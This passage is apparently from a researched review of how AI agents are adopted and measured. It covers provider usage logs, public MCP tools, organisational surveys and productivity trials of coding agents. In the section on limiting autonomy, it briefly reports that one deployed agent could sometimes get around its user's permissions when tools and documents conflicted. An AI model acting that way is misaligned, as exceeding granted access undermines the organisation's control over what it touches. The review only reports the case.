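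The comparison with METR is the weakest part, because METR's figure is the time a person would need for the task, while a turn's length is the time the agent runs. An agent that does five hours of human work in 40 minutes would already be working at the limit of its ability. Anthropic itself says the figures are not directly comparable. A 50% success rate may also be too low for real work, where someone has to find and fix the failures.

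The smooth rise suggests that something besides new models lengthened the turns, but this could have been a gradual improvement in the product or a change in who used it. Neither would show that models had unused ability. The results from Anthropic's staff don't clearly show unused ability either. Success rose as interventions fell, as one would expect if people gave the agent more freedom as it improved.

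Most turns may be short because most requests are small, such as changing one line of code. Researchers could test for an overhang directly by assigning similar tasks to agents under close and loose supervision and comparing the results. Anthropic's logs cannot replace such a test, because users choose how closely to supervise each task.

### Who makes the decisions in a coding session

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. For each session, a Claude model listed the meaningful decisions, separated planning (what to do) from execution (how to do it), and judged whether the user or the agent had made each decision. In the online shop with the tax fault, choosing to charge tax by delivery address would be planning, and choosing which file to edit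 would be execution.

On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions but 20% of the execution decisions. A typical session had about four turns, and Claude took around ten actions per prompt. Claude took about 16 actions per turn when it made more than 80% of the planning decisions, and about eight when the user made more than 80% of the execution decisions. In about 2% of sessions, Claude averaged over 100 actions per prompt.

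These percentages count every decision equally, although one mistaken plan can do more harm than many poor choices of file. They also cover only sessions in which a person converses with the agent. Anthropic excluded automated runs, in which a program starts Claude Code with a single prompt or runs it as part of a larger system, but acknowledges that these are a substantial share of activity. People probably make a smaller share of the decisions in those runs, so the 70% would be too high for Claude Code as a whole.

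Writing, fixing, testing and orchestrating code made up about 56% of the sessions. Another 17% involved operating software, for example deploying or monitoring it. Planning and exploring existing systems accounted for 14%, and data analysis and prose for 13%. Over the seven months, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share spent on data analysis and prose grew from about 10% to 20%. The use of a coding product for other office work can therefore grow without showing up in a catalogue that lists Claude Code as a "coding agent".

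Claude also rated each user's expertise in the task. A prompt from a novice led to about five actions, compared with 12 for an expert. Sessions reached "verified success", which requires hard evidence such as passing tests, 15% of the time for novices and 28% to 33% of the time for users rated intermediate or higher. But Claude judged expertise and success from the same transcript, and one sign of expertise was whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user. A session that went well may therefore have made its user look more expert.

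Public code also provides evidence of coding-agent use outside Anthropic's own products. A study of 128,000 public repositories, cited by Anthropic, found signs of coding-agent activity in an estimated 16% to 23% of GitHub projects at the end of October 2025. A follow-up found rates more than twice as high among projects created later. Anthropic says that the share of GitHub projects with such activity has more than doubled since late 2025, but the follow-up concerns new projects, and the share among all projects would rise more slowly. The method detects agents through labels naming them as co-authors and through their configuration files, so it misses agents that leave no such traces and includes projects in which an agent contributed very little.

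### What tools developers publish for agents

Anthropic's API records cover only agents that run on Claude. MCP tools also work with other companies' agents, and developers publish many of them openly. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) uses these tools to study more broadly the actions agents can take. Stein, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, collected 177,436 tools from 19,388 MCP servers on GitHub and Smithery, an MCP server registry.

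Claude Sonnet 4.5 sorted the tools into three groups by their direct effect:

- *Perception tools* read or retrieve data, for example by searching Ticketmaster for tickets.
- *Reasoning tools* analyse data or ideas, for example by working through a biomedical research question.
- *Action tools* change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file, sending cryptocurrency or clicking a button on a website.

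Fourteen human experts checked samples of 100 tools each and agreed with the model's choice 81% of the time.

The number of public tools grew 36-fold, from about 4,900 in January 2025 to 177,000 in February 2026. MCP was two months old at the start of this period, so part of the growth came from developers adopting a new standard for connections they would otherwise have built in other ways. The early figures are approximate because Stein recorded the tools on older servers as they stood on 1 October 2025 and counted them from the server's creation date. A tool added in summer 2025 to a server created in December 2024 would be counted from December.

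AI agents have made it easier to write tools for other agents. The share of new servers with signs of AI assistance in their first month rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026, and Claude Code accounted for most of it. Stein detected assistance from labels and configuration files, as in the GitHub studies, so the true share is probably higher. When an agent can produce a server in an afternoon, the number of published tools is a weaker measure of demand.

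Software development and other IT work accounted for 67% of the tools, followed by business management, finance and customer service at 18%. When Stein counted server downloads, software and IT's share rose to 90%, while the share for business, finance and customer service fell to 5%. Developers evidently built many business tools that got few downloads.

Action tools grew from 27% to 65% of downloads over the 16 months. General-purpose tools, mainly for controlling a browser or a whole computer, drove much of this growth. They matter for safety because a company can judge their risks less easily than those of a tool that only transfers cryptocurrency. A browser tool, for example, can do almost anything a person can do on the web. The shift towards action tools is in what people download. Among all published tools, action tools made up just 36%, and perception tools were the largest group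 at 51%.

To estimate the stakes, Stein matched each tool to a task in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, and then to an occupation that involves the task. O*NET includes survey data from workers on how much their decisions affect other people and their employer's reputation and finances. Stein treated a score below 50 out of 100 as low stakes, 50 to 75 as medium and above 75 as high. Most action tools supported medium-stakes occupations such as computer systems administration, but finance had an unusually large number of action tools for high-stakes occupations.

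The score describes the occupation, so it can mislead readers about a particular tool. Some medical tools process images and cannot authorise a prescription, but they still get the high score assigned to medical work. A file-editing tool gets a medium score even if the files control a hospital's computers. The method is more useful for finding fields that deserve a closer look than for judging individual tools.

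Stein tracked public MCP servers able to make payments in a trial with the UK's financial authorities. Their number rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026, with a trend towards tools for cryptocurrency payments, which regulators oversee less closely and users can less easily reverse. Payment servers increased about 34-fold, close to the 36-fold growth in tools overall. Payments therefore probably did not become a much larger part of the public tool supply, although the number of payment tools that could cause harm grew greatly. The count does not measure how many payments agents made. Stein proposes that regulators use it to decide which companies to interview and which to ask for usage data.

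### Why a download is not a use

Monthly downloads of MCP servers from two public registries, NPM and PyPI, rose from 0.08 million to 14 million between January 2025 and February 2026. These counts don't measure use, since an agent might call a downloaded server's tools thousands of times or never.

Repeated installations inflate the count. A developer who sets up a coding agent on a new virtual machine may download the same server again, so a company that creates a new machine for every test could generate hundreds of downloads in a day. The count also leaves out remotely hosted servers, private copies, saved installations and most people who connect Claude or ChatGPT to a ready-made service through the app's menu, since they usually download nothing from these registries. Stein could match only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers to download figures and cautions that these figures may mostly show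 which tools developers are trying out.

To calculate the shares of perception, reasoning and action tools, Stein also assumed that each download of a server counted as one use of every tool in it. Registries count downloads by server, and a server may contain many tools. Suppose a browser server has 18 tools for clicking, typing and scrolling and two for reading pages. One download adds 18 uses to the action total and two to perception, even if the agent only reads pages. A popular server can therefore raise the action share because its developers divided its functions into many small tools.

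Smithery records uses of servers, including remotely hosted ones, so it offers a partial check on the download counts. IT tools accounted for 80% of uses on Smithery, compared with 90% of downloads from the other registries. Downloads therefore probably overstate software work's share, but software is still by far the largest field.

Downloads are also an imperfect guide to where users are. About half of the downloads with known locations came from the United States, though the paper's conclusion gives 57%. The figures come from PyPI, whose users are mostly Western, and they are based on the address of the computer that downloaded the file. If a developer in Kenya sets up an agent on a rented server in Virginia, the download counts as American.

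### OpenAI's records of Codex

OpenAI released Codex, its agent for coding and other computer work, in April 2025. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that Codex's weekly active users increased more than fivefold between 1 January and 1 June 2026. Growth was faster among non-developers, although software work was still the most common use. All the researchers were OpenAI employees or paid contractors.

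Fewer than 1% of active personal users of ChatGPT or Codex had used Codex in the previous 28 days, compared with 17.3% of users in outside organisations and almost everyone at OpenAI. OpenAI's staff have no usage limits and receive training, so their habits show what is possible with few obstacles but are a poor guide to the typical office.

Running several agents at once followed a similar pattern. In one week of June 2026, about two thirds of outside users never had two Codex tasks running in parallel, while nearly 29% of users at OpenAI had five or more running at some point. The median OpenAI employee's agents ran for a total of 2.5 hours on 11 June, while those of the heaviest 1% recently ran for about 71 hours or more in a day. Daily totals can exceed 24 hours because the researchers added up the time of agents working in parallel.

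Johnston and colleagues also used a model to estimate how long each request would take an experienced person. In December 2025, 2.1% of personal Codex users sent at least one request estimated at more than eight hours. By May 2026, 25.6% did. This percentage rises when people attempt larger tasks, but also when they simply send more requests. If one request in 100 is that large, someone who sends two a month has a 2% chance of sending a large one, and someone who sends 30 has a 26% chance. The share of all requests that are this large would be a better measure of how the tasks changed.

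The distinction between agents and chatbots is also less clear in the logs than in the products' names. In one week of June 2026, 60.3% of Codex turns and 21.9% of ChatGPT turns used an outside tool. By Anthropic's tool-based definition, those ChatGPT turns were agent use, while some Codex conversations were ordinary chat.

Businesses use chat for a wider mix of work than they use agents for. Chatterji, Holtz and Rakholia (2026), in *How Organizations Use AI*, found that employees with ChatGPT Enterprise use it for writing, communication, technical work and combining information, across job functions and levels of seniority. The concentration of agents in software therefore probably does not mean that other workers have no use for AI.

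### Perplexity and OpenRouter

Perplexity's records differ greatly because its Comet browser is a consumer product. Yang, Yonack and colleagues (2025), in *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents*, studied Comet's use on desktop computers between July and October 2025. They counted a query as agentic only if the agent took control of the browser or acted in another application, such as an email program. A web search did not count, although it would under Anthropic's definition.

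Personal use made up 55% of these queries, professional use 30% and educational use 16%. By topic, 36% were about productivity, such as editing documents and managing accounts, and 21% were about learning and research. Media and entertainment accounted for 16% and shopping for 10%. The most common task was help with course exercises. The agent worked on Google's document services in about 12% of queries and on GitHub in less than 2%.

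The sample over-represents private use because Yang and colleagues excluded business accounts, so the professional share is probably higher across all of Comet. Perplexity also opened the browser to university students in early September, at the start of term, which may have increased the share of coursework. People with access on the first day also had a large influence, as they made up 4.3% of users but sent 18.9% of the agentic queries.

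A later Perplexity study, *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues, 2026), tried to measure how much work an agent takes over. It matched sessions that began with nearly identical queries in Perplexity's search service and its agent, Computer. The agent worked on its own for 26 minutes per session, compared with 33 seconds for search. Matching the first query helps to compare similar tasks, but the users chose the product themselves. People who type "compare these three suppliers" may choose search when they want a short answer and the agent when they expect a finished report.

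Perplexity sells Computer, and PPC Land's *Perplexity co-authored the study that praises its own AI agents* points out that three of the four authors work for the company. The same concern about conflicts of interest applies when Anthropic and OpenAI study their own products. Outside researchers can check Stein's count of public tools against the repositories but cannot inspect a provider's private logs.

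OpenRouter passes requests from developers to models made by many companies, so its records cover more than one provider. OpenRouter's *The 2025 State of AI Report* presents an analysis, done with the investment firm a16z, of more than 100 trillion tokens (the small units of text that models read and produce). The resulting paper, *State of AI* (2026), emphasises the popularity of coding and creative roleplay and the rise of agentic use.

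Stein compares these data with other records and reports that programming accounted for 58% of tokens and that tool calling had reached about 15% by late 2025. Stein treats the 58% as evidence about agents, but if only about 15% of tokens involved tool calls, much of the programming must have been done without agents, for example by developers who asked a model for code and pasted it in.

### How the unit of counting changes the result

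A company's agents might complete 10 coding sessions and 30 travel bookings in a day. If each coding session takes 60 tool calls, because the agent repeatedly reads files, makes edits and runs tests, and each booking takes five, coding would account for 80% of activity measured by tool calls (600 of 750) but only 25% measured by sessions (10 of 40).

In general, let s be coding's share of sessions and k the number of calls in an average coding session divided by the number in an average session of other kinds. Coding's share of calls is then

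sk ÷ (sk + 1 − s).

In the example, s is 0.25 and k is 12, which gives 0.8. The calculation also works in reverse: if half of all calls are for coding, coding makes up about 8% of sessions when k is 12 and 25% when k is 3.

Anthropic found that software engineering accounts for nearly half of tool calls. However, it cannot group its customers' calls into sessions, so nobody can calculate from the sample how many calls a session contains. Anthropic warns that work with many steps, such as repeated file edits, is overrepresented. A few per cent of calls could come from many short customer-service or booking sessions, so the title of The Decoder's article, *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, draws too strong a conclusion.

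In OpenAI's data on outside organisations, 17.3% of users had used Codex in the previous 28 days, but Codex produced 63.3% of the output tokens across Codex and ChatGPT. These figures imply that the average Codex user generated about ten times as many tokens in Codex as the average user of either product generated in ChatGPT. An agent's share of tokens can therefore greatly overstate the share of people who use it.

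Usage shares can depend on the method of averaging, even when the unit stays the same. Johnston and colleagues found that Codex produced 88.3% of all tokens generated by engineers in outside organisations, but its share of each engineer's tokens averaged only 26.8%. For example, if nine engineers each generate 10,000 tokens in ChatGPT and a tenth engineer generates a million in Codex, Codex produces about 92% of the group's tokens. The average of the engineers' individual Codex shares is only 10%, because nine have a share of zero and one has a share of 100%.

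The table compares the main figures for software or computing across the different records.

| Source | Unit | Share | What the share covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Tool calls | Nearly 50% | Software engineering through Anthropic's API |
| Stein | Published tools | 67% | Software development and IT |
| Stein | Server downloads | 90% | Servers mainly for software development and IT |
| *State of AI* | Tokens | 58% | Programming, including use without agents |
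| Yang and colleagues | Agentic queries | 30% | Queries from people in digital technology jobs |

The last figure groups queries by the user's occupation, which Yang and colleagues inferred, and not by whether the queries involved coding. A programmer who asks Comet to find a hotel adds to the share for digital technology, while a teacher who asks it to write code does not. Only 41% of the agentic queries from digital technology workers concerned productivity, the topic that includes programming.

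The best unit for measuring agent use depends on the question. Tool calls are useful for estimating how often an agent could make a mistake, and tokens are useful for estimating computing costs. A government planning worker training would need to count people, since one engineer running agents all day can produce more calls than a whole office that uses them once a week.

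## Surveys and interviews with organisations that deploy agents

Researchers have surveyed and interviewed the engineers who build agents and the managers who decide whether to use them, to learn what usage logs don't show, such as why a company makes its agent stop after a few steps and how many companies have tried agents at all. Reported adoption varies widely. In 2025, about 1% of British firms reported using agentic AI, while 62% of respondents to a global survey by the consultancy McKinsey said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents.

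### What engineers report about deployed agents

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 306 people who build agents and interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025. Every survey question was optional, and only 111 respondents said what stage their system had reached. The main results cover 86 systems in production or in a pilot, which the paper calls "deployed". Fourteen of the interviewed teams had a system in full production and six were running a pilot.

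Far fewer than 306 people stand behind each of the best-known results.

| Finding | Sample |
|---|---|
| 68% of agents run at most ten steps before a person has to intervene | 60 surveyed systems |
| 70% use off-the-shelf models without further training | 14 of 20 interviewed teams |
| 74% use people to check the quality of the agent's work | 31 survey respondents |
| 38% rank technical performance, which includes reliability, first | 29 survey respondents |

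Even a random sample of 60 systems would leave the 68% figure uncertain by about 12 percentage points either way. This sample was not random, because the researchers recruited people through agent-building events, an online course at Berkeley, social media and their own contacts. They advise readers not to treat the percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

The 68% figure refers to a limit, since the question was how many "steps or cycles" an agent can run before it needs user input. Of the respondents, 47% chose "four or fewer". A typical run may be shorter than the limit, and one engineer may count a whole document search as a step while another counts each tool call.

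Respondents to Pan and colleagues' survey could select every evaluation method they used. Of these, 74% selected human evaluation and 52% selected a language model as a judge, with 39% selecting both. Pan and colleagues write that 74% depend primarily on human evaluation, but the answers don't show which method mattered most. Human evaluation also includes expert reviews and deliberate attempts to make the agent fail, so the 74% is not the share of agents whose actions a person approves.

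The evidence that reliability is the chief difficulty is even weaker. Of the 29 respondents who ranked five categories by importance, 11 put "core technical performance" first, but that category also covers speed, computing resources and the ability to serve more users. The interviews support the conclusion better. Several teams had no ready-made tests for their task, saw more mistakes as tasks became more complex, or struggled to connect the agent to older company systems.

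Reliability also helps explain why 14 teams rely on prompting, which means writing instructions for a ready-made model instead of training it further. A team that trains its own version may have to repeat the work when the supplier releases a new model. Even without extra training, an upgrade can break a working process, and some teams kept an old model running for this reason.

### Why teams limit autonomy

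Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams fixed the main sequence of work in advance. One AI agent for insurance always looks up the patient's coverage, checks whether the treatment is medically necessary, and then identifies risks. It decides how to complete each step but cannot change the order. This comes close to what Anthropic called a workflow in its 2024 essay.

Errors can build up over a long run. Suppose an agent gets each step right 98% of the time and never corrects its own mistakes. It would complete 10 steps without an error about 82% of the time, but 50 steps only about 36% of the time. A check after 10 steps lets a person correct a mistake before the agent builds on it.

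A coding agent can catch some of its own mistakes by running tests, but the insurance agent's developers may not learn of a mistake until the company loses money or a patient's approval is delayed. An expert who reads the agent's work can catch the mistake sooner.

Teams also restrict what an agent can change. Six give their agents read-only access. In one case, the agent diagnoses a fault in an online service and proposes a repair, but engineers carry it out. Three teams run their agents in a sandbox, a copy of the system cut off from the live one. Another team gave its agent the same permissions as the employee using it, but the agent could sometimes get around them when tools and documents had conflicting permissions. Only one team let its agent explore freely, inside a sandbox with strict automated checks.

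These restrictions are easier to tolerate because few of the tasks are urgent. Of 53 surveyed systems, 66% could take minutes or longer to respond. Interviewees said that an agent that needed five minutes was still more than ten times faster than giving the job to a colleague. Many teams also started with their own employees as users, since a mistake inside the company does less damage and someone is usually available to correct it.

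When Pan and colleagues added prototypes and research systems to the sample, the agents ran for more steps without human intervention. They take this as evidence that teams deliberately reduce autonomy on the way to production. But they compared different systems rather than following the same ones over time, so the less autonomous projects may have been the ones that reached users. The interviews are stronger evidence, because engineers described choosing the limits themselves.

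The teams interviewed were using models such as Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3. Better models may make fewer mistakes and so need fewer checks on long tasks. Some limits may remain, however, because a better model would not make an insurer's feedback arrive any sooner.

### Adoption in McKinsey's surveys

McKinsey has asked about agents in two successive annual surveys. In the summer of 2025, 1,993 people in 105 countries responded. Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues (2025) reported that 62% of organisations were at least experimenting with agents, including 23% that were scaling them somewhere in the business and 39% that were still experimenting or running pilots.

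A year later, *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reported results from 1,719 people in 97 countries. The share of respondents whose organisations were scaling agents in one or more business functions rose from 27% to 40% at organisations with annual revenue of at least $1 billion, and from 21% to 22% at smaller ones.

Most of the growth in scaling at large organisations came from those already trying agents. The share experimenting or running pilots fell from 43% to 33%, while the share with no agents fell only from 30% to 27%. The share at least experimenting therefore rose by three percentage points, from 70% to 73%, compared with the headline rise of 13 points in the share scaling agents.

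The 2026 survey had 595 respondents from large organisations, so chance alone is unlikely to explain a 13-point change, but a change in who answered could explain part of it. McKinsey weights its data by each country's share of the world economy, but this does not make the respondents typical of companies in their country. Among respondents who use AI in their own work, 72% were executives or senior managers, who may know the company's plans better than what its staff do each day.

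The spread of agents had no visible effect on the number of organisations reporting higher earnings from AI. In 2026, 37% of respondents credited AI with at least some contribution to earnings before interest and taxes, compared with 39% in *The state of AI in 2025* (2025). These figures would not capture a company's gain growing from 1% to 4% of earnings, but the share crediting AI with at least 5% of earnings and a "significant" effect also stayed at about 6%.

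Both questions cover all AI, including chatbots and older forecasting systems, so they cannot isolate the effect of agents. Respondents also have to estimate what earnings would have been without AI. Measuring output at particular firms avoids some of this guesswork.

### Deloitte's survey and official statistics

The consultancy Deloitte surveyed 501 leaders in the United States between April and June 2026 and, according to CIO Dive, published the results on 12 August. It found that 42% of their organisations were testing or using a few agents, 43% were expanding them across functions, and 15% were using several coordinated agents on a large scale.

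Every respondent worked on their organisation's agent strategy or put it into practice. All the organisations surveyed were at least piloting agents, so the 15% is a share of adopters. If 60% of all comparable organisations had reached the pilot stage, for example, 15% of those would be 9% of the total.

Government statisticians usually try to represent all firms, including those with no interest in AI. *AI Adoption Research* (2026), from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), is based on telephone interviews with 3,500 businesses with at least five employees between February and May 2025. Sixteen per cent used AI, and 7% of those were using or piloting agentic AI, which works out to about 1% of all firms.

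Even this low figure may include systems that are not agents. Few of the businesses that DSIT interviewed in depth had heard of agentic AI, and very few could define it. Of the 59 survey respondents who said they used it, 13% said they had done so for more than two years. They would have had to start by spring 2023, when Auto-GPT had only just appeared, so some were probably thinking of older automation. Other businesses may have used an agent inside a familiar product without knowing the term, which would make the figure too low.

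Official figures for AI in general are more plentiful, but they depend heavily on which businesses are counted. ONS's *Business insights and impact on the UK economy* (2026) reports that 29% of British businesses used AI in June 2026, up eight percentage points in a year. The UK government's *UK business data survey 2026* (2026) reports AI use by 41% of businesses that handle digitised data.

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) reports that 18% of US firms used AI in a business function between November 2025 and January 2026. Weighting firms by their number of employees raises the share to 32%, because large firms are more likely to use AI. The 32% is the share of employment at firms that use AI, not the share of workers who use it.

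Small changes in a question can also affect survey results. The survey behind the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) used to ask about AI "in producing goods or services". In November 2025, the Bureau began asking about "any business function", which includes work such as accounting and marketing. Comparing results from before and after that date would mix real growth with the effect of the broader question. The Federal Reserve (2026) cites a review of 16 surveys in which estimates of AI use at work in mid-2024 ranged from about 5% to 40%.

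### Why the headlines differ

| Survey | Who answered | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singla and colleagues | People in organisations worldwide, 2025 | At least experimenting with agents | 62% |
| Tinkoff and colleagues | People in organisations with revenue of at least $1 billion, 2026 | Scaling agents in at least one function | 40% |
| Tinkoff and colleagues | People in smaller organisations, 2026 | Scaling agents in at least one function | 22% |
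| Deloitte | Leaders in US organisations already piloting agents, 2026 | Large-scale use of several coordinated agents | 15% |
| DSIT | UK businesses with at least five employees, 2025 | Using or piloting agentic AI | About 1% |

Surveys can describe the same organisation differently and all be accurate, because they use different criteria. For example, a large retailer might use a customer-service agent to handle refunds across the country while its finance department pilots another agent for invoices. McKinsey would count the retailer as scaling agents, because one function is enough. Deloitte would probably not put it in the top 15%, since the two agents don't work together. Pan and colleagues would count either agent as "deployed", including the one still in a pilot.

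"Scaling" is the vaguest of these terms because McKinsey's report sets no minimum number of users or tasks. The report also gives a different figure for 2026, about two in ten respondents, for scaling agents across the whole organisation, which is a stricter condition than scaling them in one function. Two articles can therefore quote different overall shares without misreading the report.

Even within McKinsey's survey, answers varied with the name used for the technology. About 20% of respondents reported scaling "software coding agents", but 10% reported scaling agents in software engineering. Some may have thought that their coding assistants didn't meet McKinsey's definition of an agent, which requires it to plan and carry out several steps autonomously. Others may use coding agents outside the software department.

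McKinsey and Deloitte both sell advice on adopting AI, and they can benefit when high adoption figures persuade clients that they are falling behind or low earnings figures persuade them that they need help. This is a reason to examine the consultancies' recommendations more closely, though it does not show that they altered their results. For instance, Tinkoff and colleagues stress that the 6% of respondents classed as "high performers" tend to redesign how they work around AI. But this group contains only 92 respondents, and organisations that were already well run may find it easier both to redesign their work and to make a profit.

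Pan and colleagues also have commercial ties. Companies including Google, Amazon, IBM and SAP supported their research with gifts, and several of the researchers work for IBM or the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo. But they published their questionnaire and sample sizes, so readers can judge how far to trust each result. For example, 83% of those who had compared an agent with an alternative preferred the agent, but this appears to mean ten of 12 people, all of whom had helped to build the agent they were judging.

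### Leading functions and industries

In McKinsey's 2026 survey, respondents most often reported scaling agents in IT (12%), followed by knowledge management (11%) and software engineering (10%). Manufacturing came last at 3%. The share for each function is well below the overall shares of 22% and 40% because organisations start with different functions. Deloitte found that scaling was most common in lower-risk, repetitive work in customer service, IT and engineering.

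Software stands out much less here than in the usage logs, partly because a survey counts a company once for each function in which it uses agents, no matter how much its staff use them. Technology companies reported the most use of agents, particularly in software engineering. Retailers and makers of consumer goods mostly used them in marketing and sales, and advanced manufacturers in supply chains and production. The figures for some industries are imprecise because few people responded. Insurance had 44 respondents, so one answer changes a percentage by more than two points.

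Finance ranks higher in the study by Pan and colleagues. Of 69 deployed systems, 48% served technology, 44% finance and banking, and 42% corporate services such as personnel work. A system could belong to several fields, so a bank's programming agent might count under both technology and finance. The researchers' contacts at Intesa Sanpaolo may also have brought more people from banking into the study.

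### Cost, abandoned projects and oversight

The engineers interviewed by Pan and colleagues in 2025 considered the cost of running a model negligible compared with the wages of the doctors or senior engineers whose time it saved. By mid-2026, about 20% of McKinsey's respondents said operating costs had constrained their organisation's use of AI, and about 10% said this about agents specifically. High performers reported this problem with coding agents about three times as often as others. Michael Chui of McKinsey explains that the price per token has fallen but the number of tokens has grown faster. Both findings could be true if each task is cheap but companies now run far more of them.

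Deloitte's respondents cited obstacles that arise before agents incur running costs. Seventy-two per cent cited a lack of unified, accessible data, 70% cited an inability to trust and govern agents, and 67% cited the cost and complexity of connecting agents to existing systems. An architect at a healthcare company said the company could afford only to add agents to existing processes, because it had to show a return within three to six months.

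None of the surveys counts the agent projects that organisations started and then abandoned. Pan and colleagues let respondents mark a system as retired, but excluded retired systems from their main results. The nearest figure is in Deloitte's *Turn AI adoption into AI advantage*, a marketing document produced with Google, which reports that only 25% of organisations had moved more than 40% of their AI pilots into production. This figure covers all kinds of AI, and pilots that have not reached production may still be running, so it does not show how many agent projects were abandoned.

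In DSIT's survey, 84% of businesses using AI reported at least some human input or checking, and 67% reported a significant amount. Among Deloitte's respondents, 61% expect most of their agents to be largely autonomous within four years, with people mainly overseeing them. Yet fewer than half of the organisations had defined how people and agents should divide the work.

In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents at organisations using AI expected it to reduce their workforce within a year, but in 2026 only 14% reported that it had.

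## Field studies and deployment reports by line of work

Managers who say that agents help may not know how much more work their staff finish. Researchers have compared people's output with and without AI tools, or given an agent a real project and asked experts to judge the result. Software suits such studies because every change to a program leaves a dated record. In customer service, finance and health care, teams that run agents have described the work in interviews but given few measured results.

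Most of the software studies count pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code that someone can check before merging them into the main version. In the online shop example, the corrected tax calculation could be one pull request. This measure is convenient but crude, because a one-line correction and a whole new checkout page each count as one.

### Randomised trials of coding tools

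METR (2026) describes two trials in which experienced open-source developers were randomly allowed or forbidden to use AI on each task. In the first, between February and June 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

The second trial began in August 2025 and covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had also been in the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, and the 47 newcomers took 4% less. Both confidence intervals also allow for no effect or a slowdown.

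METR does not trust these newer estimates, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 by hand. If developers withhold the tasks where AI saves the most time, the trial measures its effect only on the rest. METR therefore thinks the true speedup is probably larger. It also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who took part.

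Agents also made task time harder to measure, because a developer who starts an agent on one task and works on another while waiting cannot easily say how long the first took. The trials provide some evidence that AI tools had begun to save experienced developers time by late 2025, but they do not establish how much.

### Rollouts inside two companies

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed records for 802 developers at a mid-sized business software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to double their merged pull requests within a year. The company paid for unlimited use of AI coding tools, which made it an unusually favourable setting for them. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 by April 2026, or 2.09 times as many, and the company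 attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI.

Only part of this increase came from AI. To separate its effect from company-wide changes, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after adoption with the output of colleagues in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46%. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using the tools, and the rest of the gain came as use accumulated.

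The gain from accumulated use is less certain, especially its size. Developers who produce more code also accumulate more AI-written lines, so high output could cause heavy use as well as result from it. Two other methods, which compare adopters only with developers who had not yet adopted, gave average gains of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows over time.

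A target based on pull requests also gives people a reason to split their work into smaller pieces. That does not seem to have happened here, since the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 changed lines. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. Adoption raised output by 44% in projects created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though the 12% gain is too small to distinguish from chance. The newer projects also use more modern technology, so their age may not explain the larger gain.

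As output grew, monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, and spending per pull request rose more than tenfold.

Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, studied a much larger rollout, to tens of thousands of engineers at Microsoft. They estimate that engineers who adopted Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot CLI merged about 24% more pull requests than they would have otherwise. The gain lasted through the four months of the study, so it was not just initial enthusiasm. The engineers already had older Copilot tools, so the 24% is the gain on top of those. The researchers work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells Copilot.

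Engineers tended to start using Copilot CLI when people around them did. An engineer's odds of trying it in a given week were 216% higher when more than a quarter of the colleagues under the same senior manager used it than when none did. Heavy users of the older Copilot were also more likely to try the new tool but somewhat less likely to keep using it.

Microsoft cut back part of this deployment despite the measured gain. Soon after the study period ended on 29 April 2026, it announced internally that most engineers would lose their Claude Code licences and should move to Copilot CLI. The company was replacing a competitor's agent with its own, so the decision does not show that agents had failed, only that a product's use can fall for reasons that have little to do with how well it works.

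The evidence on who gains most is mixed. MIT Sloan reports that less experienced developers gained more when three technology companies introduced an earlier coding assistant. In a study by He and colleagues, the gains of junior and senior engineers did not differ significantly. Managers gained the most, about 86%, possibly because the tools let people who had written little code contribute more.

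### Why more code need not mean more finished products

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) follows software through several stages of production, using records from more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. It matches each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. The study covers three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; "sync" agents, which work alongside the developer; and "async" agents, which take an assigned task and return a proposed change. Async agents come close to L4 on the autonomy scale, because the developer's main role is to approve the result.

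Autocomplete raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by about 40%. Adding synchronous agents brought the total gain to 140%, and adding asynchronous agents brought it to 180%. But the number of projects developers worked on rose by only 50%, and releases by 30%.

The gap between 180% more commits and 30% more releases slightly exaggerates how much of the gain is lost before release. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the researchers did not calculate an effect on releases for async agents, which cannot release software directly. For the tools that both measures cover, commits rose 140% and releases rose 30%, which is still a large gap.

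Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to the human work that remains. People still have to decide what to build, review the changes, test the product and prepare it for release. If agents speed up only coding, these stages become the bottleneck. The researchers estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort. This measures how easily one can replace the other, and a value this low means that extra code does little to make up for a shortage of human work.

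A simplified version of their model shows how strong the limit is. Let X be the amount of code and H the human work needed to turn it into a product, and give them equal weight. With an elasticity of 0.25, output is

Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3).

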